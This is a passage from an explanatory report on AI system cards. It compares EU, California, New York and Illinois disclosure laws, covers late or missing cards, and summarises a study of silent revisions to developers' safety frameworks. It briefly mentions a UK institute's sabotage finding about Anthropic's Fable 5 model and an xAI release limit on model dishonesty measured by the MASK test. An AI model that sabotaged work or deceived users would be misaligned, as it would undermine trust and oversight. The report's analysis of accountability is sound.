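| Results of risk tests | scores with margins of error | results published at release | detail on each risk | tests for dangerous capabilities |
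| Elicitation | prompts, tools and limits | code and prompts | none | disclosure of the strategy |
| What would change the decision | scores and other evidence | risk thresholds | none | measurable thresholds |
| Safeguards | which ones were on during the test | their measured effect | jailbreak tests and mitigations | plans for reducing each risk |
| Outside checks | confirmation of withheld details | names of outside testers | red-team results | outside tests and reviews |

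The Atlas has no subject for elicitation or for what would change the decision. This helps explain how a developer can get 80% on it and still leave readers unable to judge a low score. These two items also seem to be the hardest for developers to supply. Reed and colleagues found neither a full account of elicitation nor a clear statement of what evidence would have overturned the conclusion in any of the three reports.

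## What must developers publish, and do they?

Developers can ignore a bad score from a researcher, but laws now require some disclosure. EU rules on the most capable models have applied since August 2025, and a California law since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027.

| Law | In force | What the public gets | What only officials or auditors get | Maximum penalty |
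|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | a summary of the framework and model report, where necessary | the full model report | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | the safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | $1 million per violation |
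| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | much the same as in California | incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | much the same as in California, plus a redacted audit report | summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports, and unredacted documents for the auditor | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

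### California asks for summaries

SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. They must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. The smaller of these developers need to report little more than a contact address, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, and its intended and restricted uses.

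Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their safety framework. They can put all of this in a system card.

The law doesn't require a summary to include scores, baselines or details of elicitation. Meta's page on severe risks from Llama 4, which named the tests but gave no numbers, might have come close to satisfying it. The law also covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a card could leave out self-harm, bias and privacy and still comply. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch", which seems fair.

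Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The public sees even less about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

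SB 53 prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The law's fines apply only to large developers, even though the ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller ones.

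The ban should deter a company from inventing a test result, but it probably does less to deter selective summaries. Anthropic, for example, left the UK institute's sabotage finding out of the summary of the Fable 5 card but included it in the body, so it would be hard to argue that the company had hidden it.

### The EU asks for evidence, but mostly in private

Developers can follow the EU's rules by signing a voluntary code of practice or show in some other way that they comply. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires a "Model Report" that is far more demanding than California's transparency report. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.)

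Signatories must report all test results relevant to understanding the model's most serious risks. They must explain how they ran and scored the tests, how they elicited the model's abilities, and, where a human baseline applies, how the model compares with people. They must also justify their conclusion that the risk is acceptable, state the safety margin they left, and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Reed and colleagues looked for something very similar in three model reports from 2025 and found it in none.

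The code also requires at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a fault, such as a broken tool that made the model look weak, affected one run in ten, five samples would include a faulty run 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Five samples are therefore a decent check for common faults but a poor one for rare ones. The EU's AI Office can ask for more.

Signatories must give the AI Office this report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. They have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken a safeguard, and they needn't publish a summary if the model counts as at least as safe as one they have already assessed. A developer that publishes a short card may therefore have given the AI Office hundreds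 of pages of evidence, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

Developers are supposed to send the report by the day they put the model on the market. The AI Office can allow a developer acting in good faith up to 15 more business days, provided the developer sends an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model.

The AI Act's fines cover incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to formal requests for information. They can also be much larger than California's. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine in California is 0.2% of revenue, while a 3% fine under the AI Act would be $15 million. The EU's maximum also rises with the company's revenue.

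### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois passed the first state law to require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Earlier laws rely instead on documents and compliance reports that developers write themselves, according to *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, though the developer can require the review to take place on site and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted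 copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

Latham & Watkins write that the audit covers compliance with the whole law, but DLA Piper (2026) quote the law as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks. The narrower reading is probably safer because it quotes the law. Under that reading, an auditor might check that a company ran the tests its framework promised, but not whether its system card describes the results fairly. Under either reading, a company with a weak framework and a dangerous model can pass, because the audit checks whether the company followed the rules.

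Finding auditors may also be hard. Latham & Watkins point out that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires.

New York's RAISE Act doesn't require an audit. It requires transparency reports similar to California's, but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Latham & Watkins' comparison of the three state laws doesn't cover false statements, so it doesn't show whether New York and Illinois ban them as California does.

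### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no fine or lawsuit over a missing or misleading card appears to have been made public under the EU or California rules. The EU has had little time to act because the European Commission could start enforcing its rules on these models only on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The lack of penalties is weak evidence that developers comply. In California only the Attorney General can sue, and a misleading card may look fine to anyone without the underlying data. Employees are probably the most likely source of a case. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General.

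A company can also avoid a violation by promising little. SB 53 makes it an offence for a large developer to break its own framework, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what would count as breaking one. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many of the frameworks say the company "may consider" a step or will act "as appropriate", and it would be hard to prove in court that a company had broken such a commitment.

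### Late, thin and missing cards

The best-known gaps date from 2025, before most of these duties applied.

| Model | Release | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | mid-April, about three weeks later |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | none |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, six weeks later |

Google said it had considered the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro to be experimental. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so didn't need a separate system card.

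Neither explanation would be enough by itself under SB 53. The law applies once a developer makes a model available for others to use, whatever its label, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could argue that an experimental release is a kind of evaluation, but that would be hard to defend for a product that ordinary people were using for their own work. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including later fine-tuning, regardless of whether the company has a better model. OpenAI has not said how much computing power it used for GPT-4.1, so that model might still have fallen outside the law.

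A delay like Grok 4's would be a clear violation for any model above the threshold, because the report has to come out before or with the model. The EU's 15 business days are about three weeks, so even a signatory with permission to delay would have been late. (That delay also applies to the report for the AI Office, so it wouldn't help a customer who wanted to read about the risks on launch day.)

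SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer decides whether a change is substantial and explains how it decides in its own framework. This leaves a large gap, because a company that updates its model every few weeks could describe each update as minor.

Campsie and colleagues claim that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with extensive documentation, which is true only if "extensive" is read strictly. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 both had cards, and xAI's documents for Grok 4.1 scored well in the AI Transparency Atlas. Still, Grok 4.6 may well have been the first Grok model with a long card.

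It is harder to decide when a company is late in publishing its evidence if it has released a system card with little evidence than if it has released no card, because the company can always say that more will follow, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Changes after publication

Recent cards from Anthropic and OpenAI include change logs, which is how readers know about many of the corrections described in earlier sections. But some entries, such as the one about Eleos's welfare findings, are so vague that readers need an old copy of the card to see what changed.

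Without a change log, readers may not know to look for an old copy. xAI published a risk framework on August 20, 2025, and within two days replaced the file with another that had the same date. The only difference was that the new file no longer listed "AISI", an abbreviation used by government AI institutes, among the organisations that helped identify topics for xAI's biological-weapons filter. xAI did not mention the edit, which may have corrected a mistake but still matters to anyone who wants to know whether a government body had advised on the filter.

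That example comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which measures how often developers disclose changes to their safety frameworks. The study doesn't cover system cards, but its results affect how to read them, because the cards refer to thresholds in the frameworks.

#### How the study worked

Louis Yiven Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions. He traced 710 commitments from one version to the next and recorded whether each stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, moved to another document, disappeared, or was new. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, who had to act, when, or how firmly. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would have learned about the change.

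Eight of the 12 pairs came with an account, and those eight had 392 material changes. The other four pairs are all from xAI, which published no accounts.

| What the developer's account said about a change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified it and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned the subject, but not what changed or in which direction | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's main figure, 64%, combines the last two rows. The figure for complete silence alone is 30%. The difference matters because a reader who learns that "safeguard requirements" have changed at least knows where to look.

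Across all 12 pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers also seemed less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. By the broad measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By the narrow measure, which counts only changes that developers didn't mention at all, the rates were 33% and 30%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The broad gap therefore comes mostly from cases where developers mentioned the subject without saying that the commitment had got weaker.

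In September 2025, Google DeepMind revised a danger level that had referred to AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. It removed the figure and the dates, leaving only "from historical rates", and described its danger levels as "sharpened".

Long explanations didn't help much. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision ran to more than 14,000 words, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were silent by the broad measure. Anthropic has published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five other revisions. Zhu checked one redline in full and found that it marked all five material changes in that revision. Anthropic's two written summaries alone would have left two of those changes silent.

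#### How reliable are the numbers?

Zhu wrote the rules for coding the changes and was the only human who applied them. Claude models helped with the first pass and did the independent checks. Because Anthropic makes Claude, this could bias a study that covers Anthropic, though Anthropic's results don't look especially flattering.

The line between a partly announced change and a silent one is also uncertain. After the rechecks, the share of completely silent changes fell from 53% to 30%, while the broad figure moved only from 67% to 64%. The broad figure also depends on how finely Zhu divided the frameworks, and fell to 49% when he counted sections instead of individual commitments. It is safe to conclude that developers' accounts omit a lot, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

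#### A change the day before a release

Zhu's records also show that Anthropic revised its separate compliance framework for the California and EU rules on June 8, 2026, the day before it published the Fable 5 system card. It changed the thresholds for novel chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, the two subjects on which the card's "below the threshold" conclusions were most debatable.

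According to the change log, the new wording reflects the dangers better. That may be true, and a company has good reason to tidy up its policies before a big release. But outsiders couldn't check whether the new thresholds were harder to reach, because the earlier versions were no longer on the site that hosts the framework when Zhu collected the documents.

SB 53 requires developers to publish and justify material changes to a framework within 30 days, but not to list each change. The EU code does require a change log for updated Model Reports, which go to the AI Office. Neither requires developers to list the edits to a public card. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. This would take very little work, since developers already know what they changed.

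### Have the laws made cards fuller or more guarded?

xAI is the best case for the view that the laws have made cards fuller. It had no card for Grok 3 in early 2025, a late one for Grok 4, and extensive documentation by the summer of 2026, after both the EU and California rules had taken effect. That fits what developers told Reuel and colleagues about giving priority to disclosures that regulation requires. But xAI had also faced public criticism over Grok 4, and its competitors were publishing more, so the laws may not deserve all the credit.

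Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing much more than SB 53 requires before it took effect, so the law can hardly explain the length of their cards. It gives them some reason to be careful about what they add, because a bare summary is enough to comply and the Attorney General could call any additional claim about catastrophic risk misleading. The good-faith exception should reduce this worry, but a company's lawyers may still cut such claims.

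The evidence that companies have become more guarded comes mostly from frameworks. Until June 2026, xAI's framework set a numerical limit for releasing a model, a dishonesty rate below one in two on the MASK test. The limit was lenient, but anyone with the score could check whether a model met it. The new version refers only to "risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security. xAI gave no reason for the change, so the law may not have caused it, but a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has less reason to put numbers in it.

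Microsoft's framework is clearer evidence that a legal minimum can replace a higher voluntary standard. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to the framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, "to align with regulatory obligations".

Zhu's figures don't settle whether SB 53 changed how companies revise their frameworks. By the broad measure, 60% of material changes were silent in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell from 78% to 72%. Both differences are small, and different companies revised their frameworks in the two periods.

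The laws have probably improved the worst cards more than the best. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited", and the law does at least make it risky for a large developer to release a frontier model with no card. Illinois's audits could do more, but auditors will compare each company with its own framework. Zhu warns that an auditor who sees only the current version will treat it as the normal standard, even if the company has already weakened it.
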